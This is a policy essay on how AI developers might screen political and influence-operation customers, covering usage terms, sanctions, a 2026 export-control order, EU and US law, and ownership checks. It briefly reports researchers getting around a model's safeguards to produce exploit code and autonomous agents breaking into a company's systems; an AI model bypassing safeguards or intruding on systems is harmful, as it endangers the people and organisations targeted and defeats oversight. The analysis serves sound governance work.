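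Meta also sells models through an API. Its terms, as recorded by the policy tracker ConductAtlas in August 2026, forbid using the service "on behalf of any third party", except by offering the customer's own products to end users. Taken literally, this could stop a consultancy from writing anything for its clients with the API, although Meta was probably thinking of people who share accounts.

Meta is stricter in its advertising business. In 2023 it barred advertisers from using its new generative tools in ads about elections, politics, social issues, housing, jobs, credit, health and finance (Fortune, 2023). The rule screens ads by category, regardless of whether the advertiser is honest.

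### Enforcing a ban or granting permission

OpenAI used to review uses before it allowed them. Its policy changelog shows that developers had to register their applications until 9 November 2022, and that until a couple of weeks before that date they also had to wait for approval. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations, three weeks before it released ChatGPT. The number of customers that followed would have made it very difficult to review every application.

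OpenAI's early political enforcement therefore came after the fact. In 2023 it stopped a Washington firm from pitching ChatGPT for political work. In January 2024 it cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Delphi's client was a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money for a candidate but must stay independent of the campaign. The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* noted that the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

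OpenAI didn't need to know much about the super PAC to decide this case, because it banned campaign chatbots regardless of who paid for them. Under a ban like that, a party that proves its identity and names all its donors still can't have ChatGPT write mass emails to its members. Screening might help OpenAI enforce the ban by showing which accounts to watch. It could also support an exception, because OpenAI can approve a prohibited use for a particular partner after reviewing the partner, the use and the safeguards. The example OpenAI gives is national security work, not campaigning.

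The same chatbot would be harder to judge under Anthropic's current rules. It would have to tell voters that it was an AI, and it could not falsely appear to speak for Phillips, so Anthropic would need to know whether he had agreed to it. The client's identity can determine whether there is a violation at all, as with the union's and the contractor's identical posts against a pension reform. Screening is therefore more valuable to a developer that allows honest campaigning, and Anthropic probably has more reason to screen now that it has relaxed its rules.

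Screening could also decide who gets permission. Anthropic already does this in cybersecurity and the life sciences, where approved customers can get adjusted safeguards. Campaigns currently need no approval to use Claude, so a compulsory check would leave them worse off unless it brought some benefit, such as fewer mistaken blocks.

The two companies differ less on issue campaigns. OpenAI's definition of campaigning mentions candidates, parties and ballot measures, and the fake householders who complained about data centres and electricity bills were not obviously writing about any of these. To tell them from real householders, OpenAI had to find out who was behind the accounts, as Anthropic would have.

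### Six hard cases

A developer could define a political or influence client as an organisation that uses a model to support or oppose a candidate, party, law or government policy, for itself or for someone who pays it. For comparison, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires authorisation for ads by, for or about candidates and parties, ads about any election or referendum, and ads about any social issue in the place where they run. This definition is so broad that Meta (2026) counts more than 18 million US entries in its public library of these ads.

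For screening, a client's activity matters more than its type of organisation. A homeless charity's appeal for blankets is not political under the draft definition, but its campaign for a housing bill is. Meta would probably count both if it treated homelessness as a social issue. Exempting all charities would be simpler, but the operator working for the UAE used a front NGO, and an exemption would encourage others to set one up.

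The union that opposes a pension reform plainly meets the definition. It is less clear how to treat the union if it asks a model for forty posts and gives them to forty members to publish as their own. The members are real and presumably agree with what they post, so this doesn't seem to be the fake support that Anthropic prohibits, but readers may still think that each member wrote their own post. OpenAI might treat the posts as lobbying, which it bans, although its definition of campaigning doesn't obviously cover them. A screening rule can't settle whether this is acceptable, but it can at least require the developer to screen the union and ask who will publish the posts.

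A public-health ministry's advert telling parents where to get a measles vaccine should stay out of scope. The draft definition excludes it because it asks people to do something for their health and takes no side on a law. But if the ministry hires an agency to praise the minister's reforms, the agency's work is political. A blanket exemption for governments would be a serious mistake, since governments were behind several of the operations that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

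A trade association's name, even if accurate, may not show who is paying for its work. Suppose an association of energy companies asks a model to draft objections to a new emissions rule. The request is in scope because it opposes a government policy. But one member may have paid for the entire campaign, which makes that member the paying client even though the association signs every letter. The developer should ask about earmarked money as well as the organisation's name.

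If a brand agency has forty retail clients and one political client, it makes more sense to screen the political project than the whole agency. Screening the whole agency would involve questions about retail accounts that are of no use to the developer, and it would give the agency a strong reason to call the political account "public affairs" or leave it out. Giving the project its own API key or workspace would let the developer tell the political work apart. The agency would still decide what to declare, as the Kenyan marketer would have done.

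Newspapers regularly endorse candidates and attack government policies. Meta exempts news publishers that it has identified, and a model developer should do something similar for editorial work. But the exemption can't depend on the customer's word, because LKM would have claimed it about 70 times for its invented newsrooms. It should also cover only the newspaper's own journalism, because a sponsored article about a mining law has a paying client, just as a consultancy's leaflet does.

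### A workable rule

These cases suggest a rule that starts from use, asks about the client, and applies scale only to organisations that speak for themselves. A customer would come into scope if it uses a model to do any of the following:

1. write or distribute political messages for a paying client, at any volume;
2. build or sell tools with which others target voters, run networks of accounts or send political messages;
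3. write or distribute political messages on its own behalf to an expected audience of more than 50,000 people a month.

A political message here is one addressed to the public or to officials that supports or opposes a candidate, party, officeholder, government, law or public policy. Screening does not cover internal work, individuals speaking for themselves, or the editorial content of an identified publisher. The developer screens only the project, not the rest of the customer's business. It can also bring a customer into scope based on evidence from the customer's use, regardless of what the customer declared.

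The figure of 50,000 is a placeholder, and each developer should set its own after seeing how many customers it would cover. At 50,000, a large union would be in scope but a village charity would not. A trade association writing to ten officials would also be out of scope, unless a member had paid for the letters, which would meet the first condition. Customers in scope would have to answer questions about the sponsor, but this would not imply that they had done anything wrong.

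The rule's largest gap is that clients can lie. LKM could have declared that it wrote local news, and its rewrites of real stories might have supported the claim for a time. A form and a filter might also both miss the warming up of fake accounts, as BBS did, because it involves no political message.

The exemptions also leave gaps. Dark Clark's reports to superiors would count as internal work, and each of the invented journalists in Bogus Bylines would have looked like an individual speaking for themselves. With narrower exemptions, developers might catch a few more operations like these, but they would also have to question real freelancers and campaign staff about routine work.

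The rule would also not cover influence work that avoids laws and politicians, such as a vendor's campaign to stir up hostility towards a religious minority without mentioning a party or policy. A developer could add social issues to the definition, as Meta does for advertising, but this might enlarge the group considerably. In Anthropic's analysis, the broad category that included social issues had about eleven times as many conversations as elections and voting.

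## What the law requires now and what a new duty could add

Adopting these conditions would be almost entirely voluntary for a developer. American law already forbids developers from serving certain customers, and European law requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of manipulation. Neither requires a developer to ask a campaign consultancy who is paying for the consultancy's work.

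### Sanctions

Every American developer must keep sanctioned parties off its service, and at least one of those parties is an influence operation that used AI. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin. According to *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, Russian military intelligence directed and paid CGE to spread false stories about candidates in that year's US election. CGE used generative AI to write the stories quickly and published them on at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another.

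The designation freezes CGE's property in the United States and bars Americans from supplying it with funds, goods or services, which would include access to a model. Sanctions law doesn't prescribe a screening procedure. But the Treasury can fine a company that unknowingly served a sanctioned party, so companies check their customers' names against the published list.

The ban extends to any company in which sanctioned persons together own 50 percent or more, and the ownership form that banks use may not reveal this. If five sanctioned people each own 10 percent of an agency, no American developer may serve it, yet each holds less than the 25 percent at which a bank would record their names. A developer that copied the banks' form would need to ask separately about sanctioned shareholders.

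In principle, sanctions cover the paying client. The ban includes services "for the benefit of" a sanctioned person, so it could apply when an agency with no Russian owners uses a model to write articles for CGE. But the agency's name isn't on the sanctions list, so the developer would have to learn of the commission some other way.

A developer that asked every vendor about its clients would still find few of them on a sanctions list, because most parties and governments are not under sanctions. The U.S. Treasury says its earlier actions addressed RT, among other Russian influence campaigns, and one of Anthropic's nine cases involved people producing material for RT. A name check might have stopped them if they had named their employer when they signed up. CGE would have been harder to stop, because it ran its AI tools on its own server to avoid hosting companies that would block it.

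### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government, concerned about hacking, used export controls to restrict who could use a particular frontier model, apparently for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

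Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running. It objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

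The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why it was doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, but only if the company has "released" it. Someone who sends prompts over the internet never receives the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. Commerce could argue that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. But the same rules exempt finished software from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it.

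Politicians of both parties also wanted an explanation. On 18 June four members of the House sent Commerce a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking for the legal basis, the evidence and the conditions for restoring access. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. By then Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, had sued the government.

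On 26 June, Commerce allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and that Anthropic had made three commitments whose exact terms are not public. One was to inform the government of malicious activity.

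That commitment is the closest an American model developer now comes to a bank's duty to report suspicious customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether it covers influence operations. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to notify officials of significant "misuse patterns" and to show them its threat reports before publication. These could well include influence cases, though the post is mostly about cybersecurity.

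### Could Anthropic have sorted its users?

Anthropic explained the shutdown by saying that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". That is a narrower problem than not knowing who its users were.

The law firm HSF Kramer also concluded that the access controls of the time could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens. It pointed out that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality, which suggests that the company had not routinely collected them before. But most outside accounts probably rely on what Anthropic said, so they add little independent confirmation. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, raised the possibility in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that shutting everyone out also served a political purpose.

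The task would have been difficult even with good records. Commerce's definition of a foreign person leaves out lawful residents of the United States, so a passport alone would not have shown whether a user was one. Greenberg Traurig also warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the order could cover foreign staff who reached the model through a business customer's internal tools. If Anthropic had sorted 200 million users with 99 percent accuracy, it would still have put two million people in the wrong group, and each foreign national it let through could have been a violation.

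Mythos 5 is a better test because Anthropic had chosen its users one organisation at a time. Anthropic cut off those users too. A developer can know that a customer is a large American bank without knowing which of the bank's engineers are Canadian. Reddie reports that when Commerce eased the order on 26 June, it avoided this problem by approving named organisations together with their foreign employees.

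The evidence supports only the conclusion that Anthropic could not reliably sort all its users by nationality in 90 minutes. A developer might still be able to check a few thousand political clients over several weeks. Political screening would be more like the June 26 list than the June 12 order, since it would check organisations and not their employees. Nationality would also be the wrong thing to check. Even if perfectly enforced, the June 12 order would have cut off a Canadian volunteer for a housing charity but not an American consultant working secretly for a foreign ministry.

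### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would have gone further in identifying customers, but only foreign customers of cloud computing companies. According to Allison and Triolo, the companies would have collected details including names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and internet addresses. The government could also have ordered a company to close a suspected hacker's account or refuse to open one. Allison and Triolo expected final rules by the end of 2024.

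The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the proposed rules. President Trump then revoked Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for reporting foreign training runs, but kept his own 2021 order on identifying foreign customers. The proposal seems to have gone no further, so cloud companies do not appear to be required to identify foreign customers today.

Even if finalized, the rule might have done little about influence vendors. The 2021 order covers services that let customers run software they choose, and sending prompts to a finished model may not count. The rule would have applied to Amazon or Google as sellers of computing power, but perhaps not to a developer that sells a model's output. It also would not have covered vendors based in the United States, whoever their clients were.

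### European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly according to the use their makers intend. Its Annex III classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. A chatbot that argues a party's case to voters is high-risk under this rule. The annex leaves out tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for organising a campaign, so a program that plans canvassing routes isn't high-risk. A tool that drafts leaflets for staff to edit is harder to classify, because voters read the result only after someone has approved it.

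The company that puts a high-risk system on the market must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to election systems, and the second to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

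These duties will usually bind the developer's customer. If a software firm turns a general model into a tool for persuading voters, the firm becomes the legally responsible provider. The original developer has to give the firm information to help it comply, unless the developer has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots may partly protect it from this duty. Anthropic allows such chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, so it may have less protection. The duties don't require either company to find out who commissioned the tool.

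The AI Act binds developers more directly through its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models. A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess every such model for four kinds of risk. One is harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. BBS's platform in Malaysia would be a good example.

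The code gives limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard, as one way to release a model in stages, but doesn't define vetting. A developer could therefore cite its screening of influence vendors as its safeguard against the manipulation risk, or it could rely on filters and monitoring instead. If it chose screening, it would have to be able to defend the choice. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British security think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the classified criteria for model access in the US executive order of 2 June 2026. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the rules for general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

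The EU's political-advertising regulation comes closest to requiring this kind of screening. Since October 2025, firms that prepare, place or publish political advertising for money have had to ask whether a job is political and record who is sponsoring it, who ultimately controls the sponsor and how much the sponsor paid. They must keep these records for seven years. In the three months before a vote, they may do this work only for EU citizens, certain residents with a right to vote, and organisations that are based in the EU and free of foreign control.

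These duties fall on consultancies, agencies and publishers. They may also fall on model developers, because "preparing" a message might include generating its text, but the regulation exempts purely ancillary services. A developer has a good argument for the exemption if it sells a general writing tool, and a much weaker one if its product writes campaign emails.

The regulation matters for screening mostly because of the records it creates. An honest consultancy in Europe should already have a file naming its sponsor, so giving that information to a developer adds little work. However, suppliers may withdraw from the market if such duties become a burden. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect, which shut out honest sponsors along with dishonest ones.

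### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced with four colleagues in July. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for yearly audits and report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

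The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, covers all nine sections and lists no duty to screen customers. This is unsurprising because the bill targets catastrophic risks. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed certain harmful acts without human oversight or escaped control. An influence operation could swing a national election without meeting any of these conditions. The bill's one ownership check applies to developers. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they would have to disclose their own beneficial owners for a federal register.

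The bill's effect on the states may matter more for political screening. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would leave them free to regulate how people use and deploy AI, so a state could probably still require sellers of AI campaign tools to identify their clients. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees on 23 July.

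Other proposals touch on the subject from different sides:

- A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A court might one day decide that reasonable care includes knowing high-risk customers, but that is speculative.
- A House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That concerns what a model can do, whoever the customer is.
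- An October bill would have a federal agency write guidance on foreign rivals who copy American models by querying them, as described by Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Such guidance might encourage better checks on foreign accounts, for commercial and security reasons.
- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed in August as introduced, would ban the distribution of materially deceptive AI audio or video about federal candidates. It would bind whoever distributes the material.
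- A House draft described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Readers of covert propaganda rarely know that anyone has deceived them, so they would make unlikely plaintiffs.

None of these descriptions mentions a duty to find out who political clients are or who pays them. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has the same gap. It requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents". That definition is so narrow that it did not cover a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by autonomous OpenAI agents, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) noted in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. An influence operation would be even further from meeting it.

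### Three ways to create a duty

If screening is to become an obligation, developers could promise it individually, agree on a common standard or wait for a statute.

| | Company commitment | Shared industry standard | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The company itself | A standards body or outside auditor | A government agency |
| Penalty | Bad publicity, or action by a consumer regulator if the company misdescribes its checks | Loss of certification or membership | Fines and court orders |
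| Legal protection for refusals | The company's contract terms | Contract terms, with the standard as evidence of normal practice | Whatever protection legislators write in |
| Competition-law risk | Low if the company decides alone | High if members agree whom to refuse | Lower for conduct that the law requires |

A company can start screening clients quickly and stop just as quickly. Anthropic loosened its rules on campaigning twice in about fifteen months, and could revise a screening promise too. A commitment made to a government is harder to drop. The Commerce Department supervises the promises Anthropic made in June and can impose a severe penalty by bringing back export controls, but Spencer Fane points out that the promises came without defined criteria for reimposing the controls or any right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. RUSI adds that companies without a common standard have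 to negotiate such terms one at a time, which leaves each in a weak position. A government could use that weakness to demand that a developer drop a political client the government dislikes.

A shared standard would make it harder for a vendor rejected by one developer to sign up with the next, as the Kenyan marketer apparently did. A recent precedent is the common scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the June order. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how hard it is to discover. Developers could write a similar document for political screening, with one definition of a political client and one set of questions about the sponsor.

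Legal risk arises when the companies also share their answers. If the main developers agreed to refuse the same consultancy, it could argue that its suppliers had organised a boycott, which American antitrust law can treat as an illegal restraint of trade. A US law lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it probably wouldn't cover a list of suspicious political clients, and ArcaMax reports that Congress has struggled to agree on a long-term renewal. Developers would face less risk if they shared the questions and evidence of specific deception, and each then decided for itself whom to serve. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer roughly followed this pattern, since Anthropic did its own investigation.

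A statute could solve the sharing problem. Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act lets banks exchange information about suspected money laundering and protects them from liability when they follow its conditions. American law also protects banks that report suspicious customers to the government. But that protection does not automatically cover refusing to do business with a customer, so a law for AI developers would have to address refusals separately. It would also have to survive a constitutional challenge if it singled out political speakers.

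Large fines could lead developers to refuse honest clients. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Suppose a screening law copied that figure, and a developer thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new consultancy was running a covert campaign that would go unnoticed for thirty days. The expected fine would be $30,000. If the consultancy paid the developer only $20,000 a year, the developer would do better to turn it away, even though it was almost certainly honest. Developers would have much less reason to refuse honest clients if the law punished them for skipping required checks but not for being deceived by a client who lied convincingly.

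## Verifying the customer, its owners and its paying client

Developers have started with the easier checks, such as collecting a passport and a company registration number. These mostly confirm things that a dishonest vendor has no need to hide. Finding out who owns the vendor and who commissioned the work is more useful but harder.

### The person who opens the account

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users to prove who they were. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona Identities, matches the face to the document and checks that a live person is in front of the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. An early version of its *Identity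 verification on Claude* said the process typically took under five minutes. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

Few users go through these identity checks. In April, an Anthropic spokesperson said they applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June another spokesperson described them as a way for users to appeal when Anthropic had flagged but not banned their accounts. Anthropic's help page also mentions access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks. Under any of these descriptions, a consultancy that had done nothing suspicious might never have to show a document.

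The check establishes that somebody with a genuine document took part in opening the account, but not who employs that person. Against influence vendors, it is probably most useful for linking accounts, which Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists among the expected benefits. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts, and finding 29 people willing to lend their faces and passports would have been difficult. A firm with thirty employees could use its own staff. Forrester also expects some users to move to providers that don't ask for ID, or to run models themselves.

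Document checks can also fail honest people. In October, holders of Russian passports living in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia said they had lost their Claude accounts after submitting their documents, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Nobody has established that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules don't ban Russian citizens. A passport is poor evidence of where someone lives and even poorer evidence of whom they work for. On OpenAI's forum, a developer wrote in *Requesting Staff Assistance* that Persona had rejected a Taiwanese identity card because the card was in Chinese and the account was in English, and that they couldn't try again with a passport.

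### The company and its directors

A company check compares the details the customer entered with an official record. It confirms that the company exists, that its name and address are right and that it hasn't been dissolved. Many registers are free to search, so the check takes minutes.

The check is also easy to pass. LKM and BBS were operating businesses, and a registry search would presumably have confirmed both. The check works better against an organisation that exists only as a website, although the person behind it can sign up as an individual instead.

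Despite its name, OpenAI's first scheme for organisations, "Verified Organization", required only one person's government ID to unlock advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now has separate business and identity checks. *API Organization Verification*, updated in the autumn of 2026, says that products may require either check or both. Buying advertisements from OpenAI requires only the business check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now includes a business check as well.

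| Evidence | Anthropic, for organisations | OpenAI, for organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and address | Required | Required |
| Registration or tax number | Required | On request |
| Representative's photo ID | Required, possibly with a selfie | Only if the product also needs an identity check |
| Representative's authority to act | Not listed | On request |
| Activities or intended use | Not listed | Customers should be ready to provide it |
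| Directors and owners | Not listed | Not listed |
| Paying client | Not listed | Not listed |

Either company may check more than its published list covers. OpenAI's review can include "compliance or risk screening", which might cover owners, and both companies could buy information from commercial databases. But the published lists would suit a software start-up much better than an agency that works for clients.

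An organisation that fails OpenAI's check can still use whatever it could use before. That makes sense if the purpose is to protect the most capable models, but an older model is enough for a vendor writing posts about electricity prices.

Neither list mentions directors, although the company register usually names them and firms such as Didit sell checks on them. Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* offers to screen the company and then each director, owner, shareholder and representative separately against sanctions lists and bad press. Common names produce false matches, which somebody has to sort out by hand. A bigger weakness is that a director may be a nominee, a real person who lends their name to the company for a fee and takes instructions from someone else. Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity since November 2025, which makes it harder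 to register a fictitious director but no harder to hire a nominee.

### Whether business accounts face the same checks

According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's July 2026 terms on verification data cover only the Free, Pro and Max plans. A consultancy would probably use a business plan or the API, which these terms do not cover.

Business customers can still be checked, because a privacy policy only governs what happens to the data. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services". The help page now has a procedure for organisations, which the early version lacked. So Anthropic has the contractual right to check a consultancy and a way to do it.

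Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to require verification of every business customer. Anthropic is introducing it for "a few use cases", and OpenAI "may ask" for it before a customer can use certain products. A consultancy could probably still get ordinary API access from either company without anyone checking its registration, let alone its clients.

### Counting the owners

The next step is to find the people who own the company. Suppose Marta owns 60 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 40 percent of a political consultancy. To get her indirect stake, multiply along the chain:

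60% × 40% = 24%

At a threshold of 25 percent, Marta isn't a beneficial owner, and the consultancy can honestly leave her off the form. Now suppose she also holds 5 percent of the consultancy in her own name. Direct and indirect stakes add up:

24% + 5% = 29%

She is now over the threshold, and the consultancy has to name her.

Multiplication can understate her influence, though. With 60 percent of the holding company, Marta can normally decide how it votes, so she controls its entire 40 percent of the consultancy, not just 24. Britain's ownership rules count her stake this way, so she would have to be named even without the extra 5 percent. Control of the companies in the chain also counts under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027. A developer that asks about ownership should therefore ask who controls each shareholder as well as what percentage it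 holds. It should also ask for a diagram, because in the first version of Marta's case, a form with a single box for "owners over 25 percent" would come back blank.

These checks take a few minutes for a consultancy with two founders. They are most worthwhile for firms with complex ownership, which also take more work to verify. For a firm with holding companies in three countries, the developer may need documents from each country, some of them in translation, and a reviewer who can read them.

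Anthropic already has an ownership rule, but for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. If Marta's holding company had its head office in Shanghai, its 40 percent stake would not trigger the ban on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the version in force since 12 November 2026 also covers control by people or organisations in those regions. This might catch a 40 percent shareholder if the other shareholders were small and passive. But Anthropic doesn't ask who the shareholders are in its business check, so it has to learn about them some other way or rely on customers to exclude themselves.

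### Ownership registers

Government ownership registers in the United States and Europe are currently of little use to a developer that would rather check these details than take the customer's word for them.

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal register of beneficial owners. Companies began filing in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so a consultancy formed in Delaware has nothing to file. Only foreign companies registered to do business in a state still had to file, and even they did not have to name American owners. The law also kept the register closed to the public. Government agencies could search it, as could banks with the customer's consent, but AI developers could not.

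Each EU country keeps its own register of beneficial owners. These were open to anyone until November 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that public access interfered too much with the owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 2026 to open the registers to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and researchers who work on money laundering. The directive also covers someone who is about to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A developer could request access on that ground, but a registrar would have good reason to refuse, because a hidden political sponsor isn't usually laundering money.

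The easiest way round this is to ask the customer for evidence of who owns it. An EU consultancy can get its own register entry and send it to the developer, and a British one can point to a public register that anyone can search for free. An American consultancy could give the developer a copy of the ownership form it completed for its bank. However, all of these records are based on what the company said about itself, so they are more useful for catching a customer who tells the developer one thing and the registrar another than one who tells both the same lie.

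### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

How far a company's documents can be trusted depends partly on who set it up. Under international standards, corporate service providers, the firms that form and sell companies, are supposed to find out who their customers are. *Global Shell Games*, a field experiment by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested whether they do.

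The researchers posed as business consultants who wanted to set up a company anonymously. They used 21 invented identities to send more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries, as Sharman explained in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). Some of the invented customers came from small, rich countries with little corruption, while others looked like corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorists. The researchers assigned the emails at random so that any difference in the replies would come from the customer's profile or the email's content. They then recorded whether each provider asked for certified identity documents, something weaker or nothing.

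Of the replies, 48 percent contained no request for proper identification, and 22 percent contained no request for any identity documents at all.

In *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report the effects of adding a sentence to some of the emails. Offering to pay a premium made providers less likely to follow the rules, while mentioning international law made no significant difference. Signs of corruption made providers less likely to reply, but also less likely to comply, perhaps because the more careful firms ignored these emails.

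In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that providers in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, complied significantly less than those in tax havens or developing countries. A consultancy's certificate of incorporation from an American state is therefore no better evidence that somebody checked its owner than one from the Cayman Islands, and may be worse.

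The researchers ended the experiment before buying anything, so some providers might have asked for a passport later. The first emails went out in 2011 and 2012, and many countries have tightened their rules since. But the effect of the premium seems likely to carry over to AI. An influence vendor that runs thousands of fake accounts may be a large and growing API customer, and the salesperson for that account won't be eager to ask who is behind it. It would be safer to give the decision to staff whose pay doesn't depend on the sale.

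### Who pays the developer

A developer can also check who is paying it by comparing the name on the card or bank account with the customer's name. This takes almost no extra work because the payment company already collects both. The bank has usually identified the account holder, so the developer benefits somewhat from the bank's checks. If an unrelated company in Dubai pays the bills of an agency in Paris, the developer has good reason to ask why.

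A mismatch between the customer's name and the payer's is often innocent. A small campaign, for example, may run for weeks on a volunteer's credit card. The developer learns little from a match when the customer is an influence vendor, because vendors normally collect a fee from the client and then pay for software from their own accounts. To trace the money to the client, the developer would have to ask for the vendor's invoices or bank statements, which is a lot to ask of a firm that only wants to write leaflets. When the vendor buys the model through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company receives the payment, and the developer may not even see the name on the card.

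### Finding the paying client

Suppose a foreign ministry pays Marta's consultancy €3 million a year, nine-tenths of its income, to turn voters in a neighbouring country against a pipeline. The ministry holds no shares, and paying more would not change that or Marta's 29 percent stake. The consultancy could fill in the ownership form correctly, attach everybody's passport and pay from its own bank account without the ministry appearing anywhere.

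The developer therefore has to ask separately, for each project, who commissioned it and whether that client is acting for somebody else. A ministry with something to hide, for example, would probably hire the consultancy through another agency.

Anthropic's commercial terms already allow it to ask an agency who is sponsoring its work, and Anthropic can hardly enforce its ban on hidden sponsors without knowing who they are.

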